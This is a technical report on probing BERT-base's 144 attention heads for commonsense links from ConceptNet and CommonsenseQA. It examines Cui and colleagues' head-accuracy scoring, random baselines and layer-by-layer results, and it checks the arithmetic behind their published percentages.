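# Locating commonsense knowledge in BERT by layer and attention head, with random baselines

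## BERT's layers and heads, and the commonsense data used to test them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018). It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words around it, and other software can use these vectors to classify the text or answer a question. Commonsense knowledge is everyday information that nearly everyone has and few people write down, such as that birds live in the countryside. BERT was trained only on raw text, so researchers have asked whether it learned such knowledge and, if so, in which part of the network. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2021) scored each of the model's 144 attention heads on whether it connects two concepts that a public database of commonsense facts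 also connects.

BERT is old and small. Its base version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters, the numbers set during training. It is still a useful test case because scaled dot-product attention, the mechanism under study, remains in wide use according to *Machine Learning* (2025). The model is also small enough for a researcher to inspect every head on an ordinary graphics card.

### Tokens, training and attention

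BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. For each token, it adds up three learned vectors of 768 numbers each, which represent the token itself, its position in the sequence, and the segment (first or second) it belongs to. Because the input includes position, a head can attend to tokens by position alone, regardless of meaning. BERT also uses two special tokens. The CLS (“classification”) token comes first, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole sequence. The SEP (“separator”) token marks the boundary between the two segments.

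Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In the main exercise, masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with some other token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT then predicts the original token at each picked position from the context on both sides. In a second exercise, it predicts whether one stretch of text followed another in the source, which is true half the time. Neither exercise uses a database of facts, so if BERT connects "bird" with "countryside" before any further training, the connection comes from the text.

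BERT-base has 12 layers, one on top of the other, and each layer contains 12 attention heads that work in parallel. A head decides how much each token draws on every other token. It multiplies the current vector of each token by three learned matrices, and so gives the token a query, a key and a value. The formula, which goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and converts the results into shares:

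$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, which is 64 in BERT-base because 12 heads split 768 numbers equally. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the products from growing with that length. The exponential step is the softmax function. For example, it turns scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens into attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, processes them further and passes the result to the next layer.

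Three properties of these weights matter when reading knowledge from them. First, they sum to 1 for each token, so a head must assign attention even when nothing in the sentence is relevant. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports heads that mostly attend to the separator tokens, heads that attend to a fixed offset such as a neighbouring word, and heads that spread their attention over the whole sentence. It also reports heads that pick out a verb's direct object or a determiner's noun with high accuracy. Second, attention has a direction, so the weight from "countryside" to "bird" can differ from the weight from "bird" to "countryside". Third, above the bottom layer, the vector at the position of "bird" already contains information from other tokens, so a weight between two positions is not strictly a weight between two words.

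### Layer and head numbers

This report numbers BERT's layers from 0 at the bottom to 11 at the top, and the heads in each layer from 0 to 11, so 8-7 means head 7 of layer 8. Layer 0 is the first layer that computes attention, not the input vectors beneath it.

This report needs a fixed numbering convention because Cui and colleagues use two. They number layers from 0 in their table of accuracies by layer and in their list of the best head for each relation. The fine-tuned model's highest accuracy, 49.22%, accordingly appears at layer 8 in the table and at head 8-7 in the list. They number layers from 1 to 12 in their formulas and in the rows of another table, which reports how well the model answers questions when its classifier sits on each layer in turn. However, that table's caption refers to the top layer as "layer-11", while the row with the matching accuracy is numbered 12. The text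 compares "layer 11 and layer 10", which fits rows 12 and 11 best. Head numbering is also inconsistent, starting at 1 in a table of heads in the top layer and at 0 in the list of best heads.

### ConceptNet and the questions built from it

The test relies on ConceptNet, a database that Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe in *ConceptNet 5.5*. It is a graph in which nodes are words and short phrases, and each edge carries one of 36 core relations. An edge and its two nodes form a triple of start concept, relation and end concept, such as (bird, AtLocation, countryside). Version 5.5 has over 21 million edges. Most come from the online dictionary Wiktionary, but much of the everyday content comes from Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a project in which volunteers typed in facts as plain sentences, and from online games made to collect such facts. A node normally stands for a word in all its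 senses, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one. Inflected forms such as "drive" and "driving" have separate nodes, joined by an edge.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) turned part of this graph into a multiple-choice test, *CommonsenseQA*. They discarded vague relations, long phrases and pairs with nearly the same spelling, which left 236,208 triples and 22 relations. They then grouped the triples in threes, each group with one question concept and three answer concepts under the same relation. For "river" and AtLocation, one group had "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Paid workers wrote three questions per group. Each question had to contain the question concept and fit exactly one of the three answers. One worker asked, "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?", which only "bridge" fits. The worker then added two more wrong answers, "stream"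 and "bottom". Other workers checked the questions, and 12,247 remained.

Accounts of the two added answers differ. Cui and colleagues write that neither is connected to the question concept in ConceptNet. Talmor and colleagues, who made the data, write that the worker picked one from ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept and invented only the other. If so, at least four of the five candidates have a ConceptNet link to the question concept, and three of those four are wrong. A link is therefore not enough to identify the right answer, which depends on the rest of the question.

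The relation label also doesn't reliably indicate what a question is about, because the workers never saw it. The question about what audiences clap for came from an AtLocation triple, though it concerns a social custom. This weakens any claim that a head that does well on AtLocation questions has specialised in knowledge about places.

People answer 88.9% of the questions correctly, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, answered 55.9% correctly when Talmor and colleagues tested it.

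### How BERT answers a question

For each question the model processes five sequences, one per candidate. Each consists of the CLS token, the question, a SEP token, the candidate and a closing SEP token. A small output layer converts the top-layer vector of CLS into a score, and the candidate with the highest score is the model's choice. Cui and colleagues compare three versions of BERT-base:

- the raw model as its makers released it, which has no trained output layer for this task and whose attention weights they simply read off;
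- a fine-tuned model, in which training on CommonsenseQA adjusts every parameter;
- a frozen model, in which the same training adjusts the output layer only and leaves the 12 layers as they were.

Any link found in BERT before fine-tuning must come from pretraining, but one that appears only afterward may come from the fine-tuning questions.

The classifier uses only the CLS vector, so fine-tuning never directly rewards a link between the answer and the question concept, as Cui and colleagues stress. Below the top layer, such a link can still affect the choice, because higher layers can carry information from the answer's tokens to CLS. In layer 11, the top layer, it cannot, because attention from an answer token to a question token changes only the answer token's final vector, which the classifier does not use. The paper does not make this point about layer 11, but it follows from the model's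 design.

### The filtered questions and two further corpora

Cui and colleagues had to find the question concept in each question to measure attention to it. They dropped 74 questions that do not name the concept in its ConceptNet form, for instance because the worker paraphrased it, leaving 1,147. They give no rule for inflected forms, so it is unclear whether "birds" would count as a mention of "bird".

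They also do not say which part of CommonsenseQA the 1,147 questions come from, but judging by the published figures, it is probably the development set, which researchers use for checks during their work. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the official split as 9,741 training, 1,221 development and 1,140 test questions, and 1,221 minus 74 is 1,147. The accuracy that Cui and colleagues report before filtering, 58.15%, also corresponds to 710 right answers out of 1,221, while no whole number out of 1,140 rounds to it. The official test set would have been impractical to use because its answers are not public.

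AtLocation accounts for 574 of the 1,147 questions in this set, about half, so the overall score largely reflects performance on that one relation. Cui and colleagues report that 15.78% of the concept pairs in their evaluation questions also occur in the training questions, and take this as a sign that strong links come mainly from pretraining. That figure covers only pairs, but individual question concepts also repeat. The full dataset has 2,254 distinct question concepts for its 12,247 questions, or between five and six questions per concept on average, and in the standard random split the same question concept can appear in training with a different answer. A fine-tuned model could therefore learn which words tend to be question concepts without learning what goes with them.

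Cui and colleagues added two larger collections of plain sentences to test the raw and fine-tuned models. They took sentences from OMCS and Wikipedia that contain exactly one pair of concepts linked in ConceptNet.

| Data | Items | Average length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered CommonsenseQA | 1,147 | 13.18 | questions with five candidate answers |
| OMCS | 37,895 | 7.63 | facts that volunteers typed in |
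| Wikipedia | 176,449 | 16.40 | encyclopedia sentences |

The extra corpora add more data, but they are less independent than they seem. ConceptNet originally grew out of OMCS, so many OMCS sentences simply state the link being tested. English Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text, so BERT may well have been trained on these very sentences. Neither corpus has candidate answers, so they can show whether a link is present but not whether BERT uses it to choose an answer. Differences in sentence length also matter, because a head that picks words at random picks the right one more often in a short sentence.

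### The dispute of 2019

The work of Cui and colleagues grew out of a disagreement over whether pretrained models have commonsense knowledge at all. On one side they place Bosselut and colleagues, Rajani and colleagues, and Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, who used BERT-large to tell true triples from false ones without any further training of the model. Their program turned a triple such as (ferret, AtLocation, pet store) into a sentence and hid some of its words. It then measured how much the first concept *h* raises the probability of the second concept *t* under the relation *r*:

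$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,h \mid r) = \log p(t \mid h,r) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

In practice they gave the first term an adjustable weight and averaged the result over both directions. On 2,400 triples, half of them false, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 78.8, against 79.4 to 89.2 for models trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples. The method did better than the trained models on candidate triples from Wikipedia, where two raters gave its 100 most confident picks an average of 3.00 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.50 to 2.61 for the trained models. This is decent evidence that BERT has absorbed many commonsense associations, but weaker evidence of precise knowledge, because the false triples were made by randomly swapping an element of true ones, and many such triples are obviously absurd.

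Lin and colleagues argued that pretraining on text cannot supply well-defined, reusable structures for explainable reasoning. Their system finds paths between the concepts in a question and those in a candidate answer in ConceptNet, an external knowledge graph, and feeds the paths to a second network alongside BERT. On their own test portion of CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy from 53.26% to 56.19% for BERT-base and from 55.84% to 57.16% for BERT-large. The graph therefore helps a little, but we can't tell from these gains how much of its knowledge BERT already had.

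Cui and colleagues also count Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, among the doubters, which is only partly fair. Klein and Nabi used the attention weights of BERT-base without fine-tuning, pooled over all layers and heads, to choose which noun a pronoun refers to. This method scored 60.3% on 273 Winograd problems, which are pronoun puzzles designed to be hard to solve from word statistics. Chance is 50%, and the earlier systems they compared scored lower. They concluded that BERT seems to learn complex relationships between entities, but added that commonsense reasoning "might require more" than a model trained on huge amounts of text.

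Closer tests of the model's output also gave mixed results. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, masked the last concept of ConceptNet triples and found the right word among BERT-base's ten best guesses in about 14% of cases. In "made of" sentences, "wood" ranked near the top for almost any object. About 64% of the top ten guesses were the same whether they asked for a word's synonyms or its antonyms. A survey by Bhargava and Ng (2022), *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, reports that BERT recalls some relations well but fills in "four" for the number of legs birds have.

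All these tests evaluate the model as a whole, and even Klein and Nabi combined the attention heads into one score. Cui and colleagues instead tested each head separately, as Clark and colleagues had done for grammar, by checking whether the answer concept attends more strongly to the question concept than to any other word in the question.

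## How one attention head is scored

In *Does BERT Solve Commonsense Task via Commonsense Knowledge?*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) treat each attention head as a simple rule. Given a candidate answer, the head returns the question word that gets the most attention from the answer, which they call the "most associated word" (MAW). The head's score, MAW accuracy, is the share of cases in which this word is the question concept. The rule needs no training.

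### The steps

1. Join the question and one candidate answer into a single sequence: CLS, the question, SEP, the candidate, SEP.
2. Run the sequence through BERT once and save the attention weights. For a sequence of 12 tokens, each of the 144 heads yields a table of 12 by 12 weights. Each row belongs to a token that gives attention and each column to a token that receives it.
3. Choose one head, and keep only the rows of the answer's tokens and the columns of the question's tokens.
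4. If the answer has several tokens, average their rows.
5. Find the question token with the largest average.
6. Record a hit if that token belongs to the question concept, and a miss if it doesn't.

Let *A* be the answer's tokens, *Q* the question's tokens, and *C* those tokens of *Q* that make up the question concept. For head *n* of layer *m*, steps 4 and 5 are then

$$\bar{\alpha}_i^{m,n} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A} \alpha_{j,i}^{m,n}, \qquad \mu^{m,n} = \underset{i \in Q}{\arg\max}\; \bar{\alpha}_i^{m,n}$$

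and the head's accuracy over *D* cases is the share of hits:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{m,n} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\left(\mu_d^{m,n} \in C_d\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Cui and colleagues write the answer as a run of tokens from $b_t$ to $e_t$ and divide the sum by $e_t - b_t$. For a one-token answer, this divides by zero unless $e_t$ is the position just after the last token. The divisor doesn't affect which average is largest, because every sum is divided by the same number. But the paper writes the hit test as a closed interval, $[b_s, e_s]$. If $e_s$ is also one position past the end of the question concept, a program that followed the formula literally would count the next token as a hit too.

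### A hit and a miss

The example question is "Where does a wild bird usually live?", with "bird" as the question concept. The weights below are invented for one imaginary head. The example assumes that "countryside", the right answer, is a single token and that BERT splits "windowsill", a wrong candidate, into "windows" and "ill".

| Token that receives attention | From "countryside" | From "windows" | From "ill" | Average for "windowsill" |
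|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| where | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| does | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| wild | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| bird | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| usually | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| live | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| ? | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| first SEP | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| the answer's own tokens | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
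| last SEP | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With "countryside", the largest weight on a question token is 0.16, on "bird", so the head scores a hit. The two SEP tokens together get three times as much weight, but they are excluded from the comparison. With "windowsill", the head would score a hit on the token "windows" alone. But when the weights are averaged over all the word's tokens, "live" gets 0.14 and "bird" gets 0.10, so the head scores a miss.

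### What each rule does to the score

Leaving out CLS and SEP matters because BERT gives these tokens so much attention. Clark and colleagues fed the model Wikipedia passages, mostly in sequences of 128 tokens. Two SEP tokens would get about 1/64 of the attention in such a sequence if it were spread evenly, but they got more than half in five successive layers in the middle and upper part of the network. Clark and colleagues suspect that attention to SEP works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. They found, for example, a head in which direct objects attend to their verbs while words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP. They also measured how much small changes in the attention weights would change BERT's predictions, and found that changes in attention to SEP made almost no difference from the middle layers upward.

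Without this rule, many heads would return SEP and score close to zero. A head that gives 95% of its attention to SEP can still score a hit under the rule if "bird" gets the most attention among the question tokens. Head accuracy thus shows how a head ranks the words of the question, and a head can rank them well while giving them little attention. Clark and colleagues left out the same two tokens when testing heads on grammar, and noted that this made little difference to most heads' accuracies. Cui and colleagues report no such comparison for commonsense links.

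The formulas don't appear to exclude punctuation from the scoring. Clark and colleagues report that heads near the top of the network often attend to full stops and commas, so a comma in the question could keep such a head from scoring a hit.

Scoring also requires a rule for combining the weights of words and phrases that span several tokens. Clark and colleagues, who had split words in about 8% of their data, average the weights *from* the pieces of a word and add up the weights *to* them, so each word's attention still sums to 1. Cui and colleagues also average over the answer's tokens, but they then check whether the single token with the largest weight lies inside the question concept, without adding up the concept's weights. If the concept is "ice cream", with weights of 0.08 and 0.07, and another word has 0.10, adding up gives 0.15 and a hit, while the published formula gives a miss.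 However, the formula also makes a long concept more likely to score a hit by chance, because the largest weight can fall on any of its tokens.

Taking only the largest weight requires no threshold, and it allows a direct comparison between a head that puts half its attention on SEP and one that puts none there. However, it ignores the size of the margin. A largest weight of 0.16 against 0.09 counts the same as 0.051 against 0.050, and in the miss above "bird" gets no credit for coming second. Narrow margins are probably common in the lower layers, where Clark and colleagues found heads that put no more than about 10% of their attention on any single word.

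The rule also accepts only one word as correct, which suits grammar better than common sense. In "Where does a wild bird usually live?", the word "wild" points to the countryside rather than a cage. A head that connects "countryside" with "wild" is scored as a miss, even though that connection is arguably more useful than the one the rule accepts.

Cui and colleagues also chose to measure attention from the answer to the question, so that they could score a head by comparing its attention across all the question's words. If they had measured from "bird" to the answer, there would often be only one answer token to choose from, and in those cases every head would be scored as correct.

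### The average head and the best head

The scoring produces 144 accuracies, and Cui and colleagues summarise them in two ways. One is the average over all heads:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{12 \times 12}\sum_{m=0}^{11}\sum_{n=0}^{11} \mathrm{acc}^{m,n}$$

The other is the accuracy of the best head:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{\max} = \max_{m,n}\; \mathrm{acc}^{m,n}$$

| Model | Best head | Its accuracy | Average of 144 heads |
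|---|---|---|---|
| Raw BERT-base | 9-0 | 46.82% | 12.38% |
| Fine-tuned BERT-base | 8-7 | 49.22% | 17.35% |

Earlier work on grammar reported the best head's accuracy, and Cui and colleagues added the average across heads to measure how much of the knowledge there is as well as whether it exists. The best head's accuracy of 46.82% means that at least one head often picks the question concept, but the average of 12.38% is not far above the 10.53% that the paper gives for random choice, so most heads don't. Fine-tuning raises the best head's accuracy by 2.4 points, about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the average by 5 points, about two fifths of its earlier value.

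The best head's accuracy and the average across heads can each mislead when reported alone. Cui and colleagues pick the best of 144 heads on the same questions they use to score it, so its accuracy is partly luck. The average can rise because a few heads improve greatly or because many improve slightly, and readers need each head's accuracy to tell which happened.

### The origin of the method in grammar

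Clark and colleagues devised this way of scoring heads for grammatical relations. They used *Wall Street Journal* text in which each word is labeled with the word it depends on. For example, "the" depends on its noun, and a direct object depends on its verb. For each head and each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They tested both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse, and compared each result with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

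No head did well at grammar as a whole. The best got 34.5% of all words right, against 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule. Some heads did much better on single relations. One found the verb of a direct object in 86.8% of cases, against 40.0% for the rule, and another found the noun of a determiner in 94.3%, against 51.7%.

They also applied the method to coreference, which means finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Their best head identified a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention, 52% for picking the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a small set of hand-written rules. This is the closest precedent for the commonsense test, because coreference depends on meaning as well as grammar.

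A correct guess means something different for common sense. In the newspaper data, each word depends on exactly one other word, which a trained annotator has marked. Even so, the heads' choices sometimes followed a different convention from the labels. For possessives, one head regularly picked the "'s" where the annotation marks a neighbouring word, and Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct. A CommonsenseQA question has only one marked concept, and nobody has recorded which other words in the question also relate to the answer.

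### Klein and Nabi's maximum attention score

For their pronoun puzzles, Klein and Nabi pooled the heads into one score. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the task is to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Each of BERT's 144 heads has a weight between "it" and each candidate. In every head the method keeps the larger of the two weights and sets the smaller to zero. The maximum attention score (MAS) of a candidate *c* is its share of everything that remains:

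$$\mathrm{MAS}(c) = \frac{\sum_{m,n} M_c^{m,n} A_c^{m,n}}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{m,n} M_{c'}^{m,n} A_{c'}^{m,n}}$$

Here $A_c^{m,n}$ is the weight between the pronoun and the candidate in one head, and $M_c^{m,n}$ is 1 if the candidate has the largest weight in that head and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with three heads, "suitcase" has the larger weight in two heads, 0.20 and 0.15, and "trophy" has the larger weight in the third, 0.30. The scores are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for "suitcase" and 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 for "trophy", so the method chooses "suitcase".

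A head with a strong preference thus counts for more than one with a weak preference, a distinction that head accuracy doesn't make. The method chooses its answer from the candidates alone, not from every word in the sentence. Its 60.3% on the Winograd problems is therefore not comparable with the 46.82% of head 9-0, which picks one word out of a whole question. On an easier set of 60 pronoun problems, the method scored 68.3%, one problem more than the 66.7% of the best earlier system, a trained network with three knowledge bases.

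### What the percentages count

The formula for head accuracy divides by *D*, which Cui and colleagues define only as the number of instances for evaluation. The published percentages don't fit the natural reading that *D* is the 1,147 filtered questions, each with its correct answer. The following checks are arithmetic on the paper's tables, which Cui and colleagues don't report.

The accuracies for all 13 relations in the table are consistent with five scored cases per question, and 12 of them are impossible with only one. For example, HasProperty has 20 questions, and the best head's accuracy on it is 54.00%. That would be 10.8 hits out of 20, but it is exactly 54 hits out of 100. AtLocation has 574 questions and an accuracy of 55.85%. The nearest possible values out of 574 are 55.75% and 55.92%, while 1,603 hits out of 2,870 gives 55.85%.

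The best-head accuracies for each layer also suggest a denominator of 5,735 (five times 1,147) rather than 1,147. In the raw model, for example, the best head of layer 0 scores 46.16%, which matches 2,647 out of 5,735 but no whole number out of 1,147.

| Best-head figures by layer | Fit a count out of 1,147 | Fit a count out of 5,735 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model (12 figures) | 2 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned model (12 figures) | 1 | 10 |
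| Expected by luck (24 figures) | about 3 | about 14 |

The last row is needed because a large denominator fits many percentages by chance. With 5,735 cases, about 57% of two-decimal figures match some whole number of hits. The 21 matches out of 24 are clearly more than chance would produce, while the three matches for 1,147 are about as many as expected by chance. Three figures fit neither count, perhaps because of rounding or copying errors. Such errors do occur. Klein and Nabi's 60.3%, for example, matches no whole number out of 273. The relations are stronger evidence because, with only 100 cases, a figure must be a whole percentage to fit.

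The factor of five suggests that Cui and colleagues scored each question's five candidates as separate cases, including the wrong ones. This would be easy to do, because BERT processes five sequences per question anyway. They also repeated the fine-tuning five times. Pooling those runs could explain the figures for the fine-tuned model, but not those for the raw model, which has only one set of weights and would give the same hits each time. The pooling of candidates is still an inference. Their code, in the GitHub repository Nealcly/commonsense, could confirm or refute it.

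If the inference is right, a head scores a hit when a candidate attends most to "bird", even if ConceptNet has no link between the two. Candidates with no such link to the question concept make up 2,294 of the 5,735 cases if there are two per question, as Cui and colleagues state, and perhaps half as many by Talmor and colleagues' account. A head that always attended most to the main noun of the question, whatever the answer, would therefore score very well.

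The overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. Head 9-0 of the raw model scores 46.82%, or 2,685 hits out of 5,735. Its accuracy on the 3,441 linked candidates could be anywhere from 11%, if the unlinked candidates produced as many hits as they could, to 78%, if every hit fell on a linked candidate. Scoring the two groups separately would give the actual figure with little extra computation, because it uses the same attention weights. A head that had learned commonsense links should do better on the linked candidates, while one with the same accuracy on both groups is probably responding to something in the question alone.

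## The accuracy profile by layer, head and relation

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues group the accuracies of the 144 heads by layer and report the accuracy of the best head and the average of all 12 heads in each layer. The uniform baseline, which is the accuracy expected from picking a question word at random, is 10.53% for every layer.

| Layer | Raw model, best head | Raw model, average head | Fine-tuned, best head | Fine-tuned, average head |
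|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (top) | 32.44 | 14.47 | 34.11 | 19.78 |
| 10 | 40.84 | 22.22 | 39.09 | 26.10 |
| 9 | 46.82 | 18.68 | 46.31 | 25.59 |
| 8 | 44.48 | 10.15 | 49.22 | 13.71 |
| 7 | 28.00 | 5.61 | 32.76 | 8.88 |
| 6 | 41.99 | 9.01 | 40.68 | 12.16 |
| 5 | 13.22 | 4.34 | 33.30 | 14.41 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 10.46 | 38.89 | 19.09 |
| 3 | 24.74 | 7.43 | 37.30 | 14.59 |
| 2 | 31.96 | 12.14 | 35.08 | 17.71 |
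| 1 | 27.64 | 11.09 | 29.01 | 15.08 |
| 0 (bottom) | 46.16 | 22.95 | 45.55 | 23.05 |
| All 144 heads | 46.82 | 12.38 | 49.22 | 17.35 |

Every layer has 12 heads, so the average in the last row should equal the mean of the twelve layer averages. It does for the raw model. For the fine-tuned model, the mean is 17.51%, but the last row gives 17.35%. Rounding can't explain this difference, though it is too small to affect any comparison below.

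### Reading the two columns

Layers can rank differently by their best head than by their average. In layer 8 of the raw model, the best head reaches 44.48%, the third-highest of any layer, but the layer's average is slightly below chance, which implies that the other eleven heads average only 7.0%. Layer 10 has a weaker best head, at 40.84%, but its other eleven heads average 20.5%. A researcher looking for one head to study would prefer layer 8, while one asking where such links are common would choose layer 10.

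In the raw model, the average head scores above chance in the first three layers (0 to 2) and the last three (9 to 11), and Cui and colleagues mark all six results as statistically significant. It scores below chance in layers 3 to 8. Layers 4 and 8 are just below the baseline, but layers 5 and 7 score about half the baseline or less, so their heads systematically favour other words.

Among the lower layers, the high accuracy comes mostly from layer 0. Layers 1 and 2 beat chance by less than two percentage points, and only because of the best head in each. The other eleven heads average 9.6% in layer 1 and 10.3% in layer 2, compared with 20.8% in layer 0, which is about twice chance.

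Head 9-0 has the highest accuracy in the raw model, at 46.82%, but the best head in layer 0 is only 0.66 points behind. If all five candidates count as cases, that is a difference of 38 hits out of 5,735. Layer 0 also has the highest average accuracy of any layer. So although the top score comes from the upper part of the network, the full table gives about equal support for locating commonsense knowledge in layer 0.

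### Layer 0 has no context to work with

This matters because layer 0 computes its attention from the token, segment and position vectors alone, before BERT has combined any words. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, multiplied out the query and the key for this first layer. They left the segment vector aside. With $t$ for a token vector, $p$ for a position vector and $W$ for the product of a head's query and key matrices, the value that goes into the softmax is

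$$z_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(t_i W t_j^\top + t_i W p_j^\top + p_i W t_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top\right)$$

The first term depends on the two words, the middle two on a word and a position, and the last on the two positions. Ke and colleagues plotted all four for a sample of sentences in a pretrained BERT and found that the middle two looked uniform. That leaves mainly preferences for certain pairs of words and certain pairs of positions.

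Segment vectors complicate this only slightly. All question tokens share one segment vector, so it adds no preference among them. The answer's segment vector adds the same preference for certain words and positions for every answer. BERT also rescales each input vector by a factor that depends only on that vector, so rescaling adds no context either.

If the example question were changed to "Where does a pet bird usually live?", the best answer would change from "countryside" to "cage". But in every head of layer 0, the value from "cage" to "bird" would be exactly the same in both questions, because the two words and their positions are the same. The words "pet" and "wild" could compete with "bird" for attention in layer 0, but they could alter the representation of "bird" that a head receives only from layer 1 upward.

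A layer-0 head can therefore find the question concept in only a few ways. It may hold a fixed association between the answer and the concept. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that first-layer weights can store such associations in GPT-2, a language model that reads from left to right. The paper splits GPT-2's first-layer attention into similar terms and examines the word-pair term without running the model on any text. For the token "Jackson", one head gave its highest values to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The heads scored from 0.29 to 0.88 at ranking the tokens that commonly pair with a given token, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

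The head may instead attend more to certain words regardless of the answer. Kamoda and colleagues also found a term that depends only on the token receiving attention. In BERT, the answer's segment vector and a learned constant in each query can have the same effect.

The remaining possible explanation for a head's good score is position. According to Kamoda and colleagues, GPT-2's first layer attends more to nearby tokens, whatever they are. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that many heads in the initial layers attend by position more than by content. If question concepts tend to appear in particular positions, a head that attends by position could score well without distinguishing one word from another.

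The table doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The high average across the whole layer is somewhat more consistent with a broad preference for content words than with a few specialised association heads. Scoring linked and unlinked candidates separately would test this more directly.

Cui and colleagues tried to rule out simple word association. They counted how often each question word occurs with the answer in one million English Wikipedia documents, and found that the question concept occurred with it most often in only 1.85% of cases. They take this as partial evidence that strong links don't rely heavily on superficial patterns. But 1.85% is far below the 10.53% expected from random choice, so the count must systematically favour other words. They mention no correction for how common each word is. Without one, "a" or "does" would nearly always occur with the answer more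 often than "bird", and the result would reveal little about how strongly "bird" and "countryside" are associated.

A fixed association could also reasonably count as commonsense knowledge, since a ConceptNet triple has no context either. The triple (bird, AtLocation, countryside), for example, holds for birds in general. If a head in layer 0 attends from "countryside" to "bird" because of those two words, it has stored something much like the triple. But it can't use the rest of the question to decide between "countryside" and "cage", which are both linked to "bird".

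### Word knowledge in the lower layers

Other research confirms that the vectors entering layer 0 already carry a good deal of meaning. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) built one fixed vector per word by averaging the word's BERT vectors over up to 100 sentences, then compared the similarity of these vectors with human ratings for 1,888 word pairs. For English, the correlation was 0.503 for the vectors entering layer 0 and peaked at 0.513 for those leaving it. On word analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "king" as "woman" relates to "man", the input vectors scored 0.220 and the highest score was 0.293, after layers 1 and 3.

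BERT's input vectors hold nearly as much information about word similarity as any single layer's output, which makes layer 0's high score less surprising. But word similarity corresponds only loosely to head accuracy, because words like "bird" and "countryside" are related without being similar, and a head's query and key matrices can pick out pairs that are not close together in the input vectors.

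In the higher layers, head accuracy no longer follows the correlation with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation is still 0.484 for the vectors entering layer 5, where average head accuracy is lowest, but it falls to 0.361 and 0.362 for those entering layers 9 and 10, where head accuracy is high again. A loss of word similarity therefore can't explain the dip in the middle layers, and word similarity alone is unlikely to explain the recovery near the top. The heads in layers 9 and 10 probably depend on something the layers below them added, but this could be grammar or the structure of the question as easily as common sense.

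Vulić and colleagues conclude that knowledge about words lies mostly in the lower layers but is spread over several of them. In every task, vectors averaged over a range of layers did better than vectors from any single layer. A peak in a profile therefore does not by itself show that the knowledge is stored there.

More recent studies have found the same general trend. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers on the vectors of 25 models, including BERT-base, to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". For English, a linear classifier was right 80% to 100% of the time in the early layers and less often in later ones. The decline was steepest in the group of models that contains BERT. They also trained the same classifiers on labels assigned at random to each word form, and these did about as well. The early layers clearly encode which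 word is present, but this accuracy does not prove that they group words by meaning.

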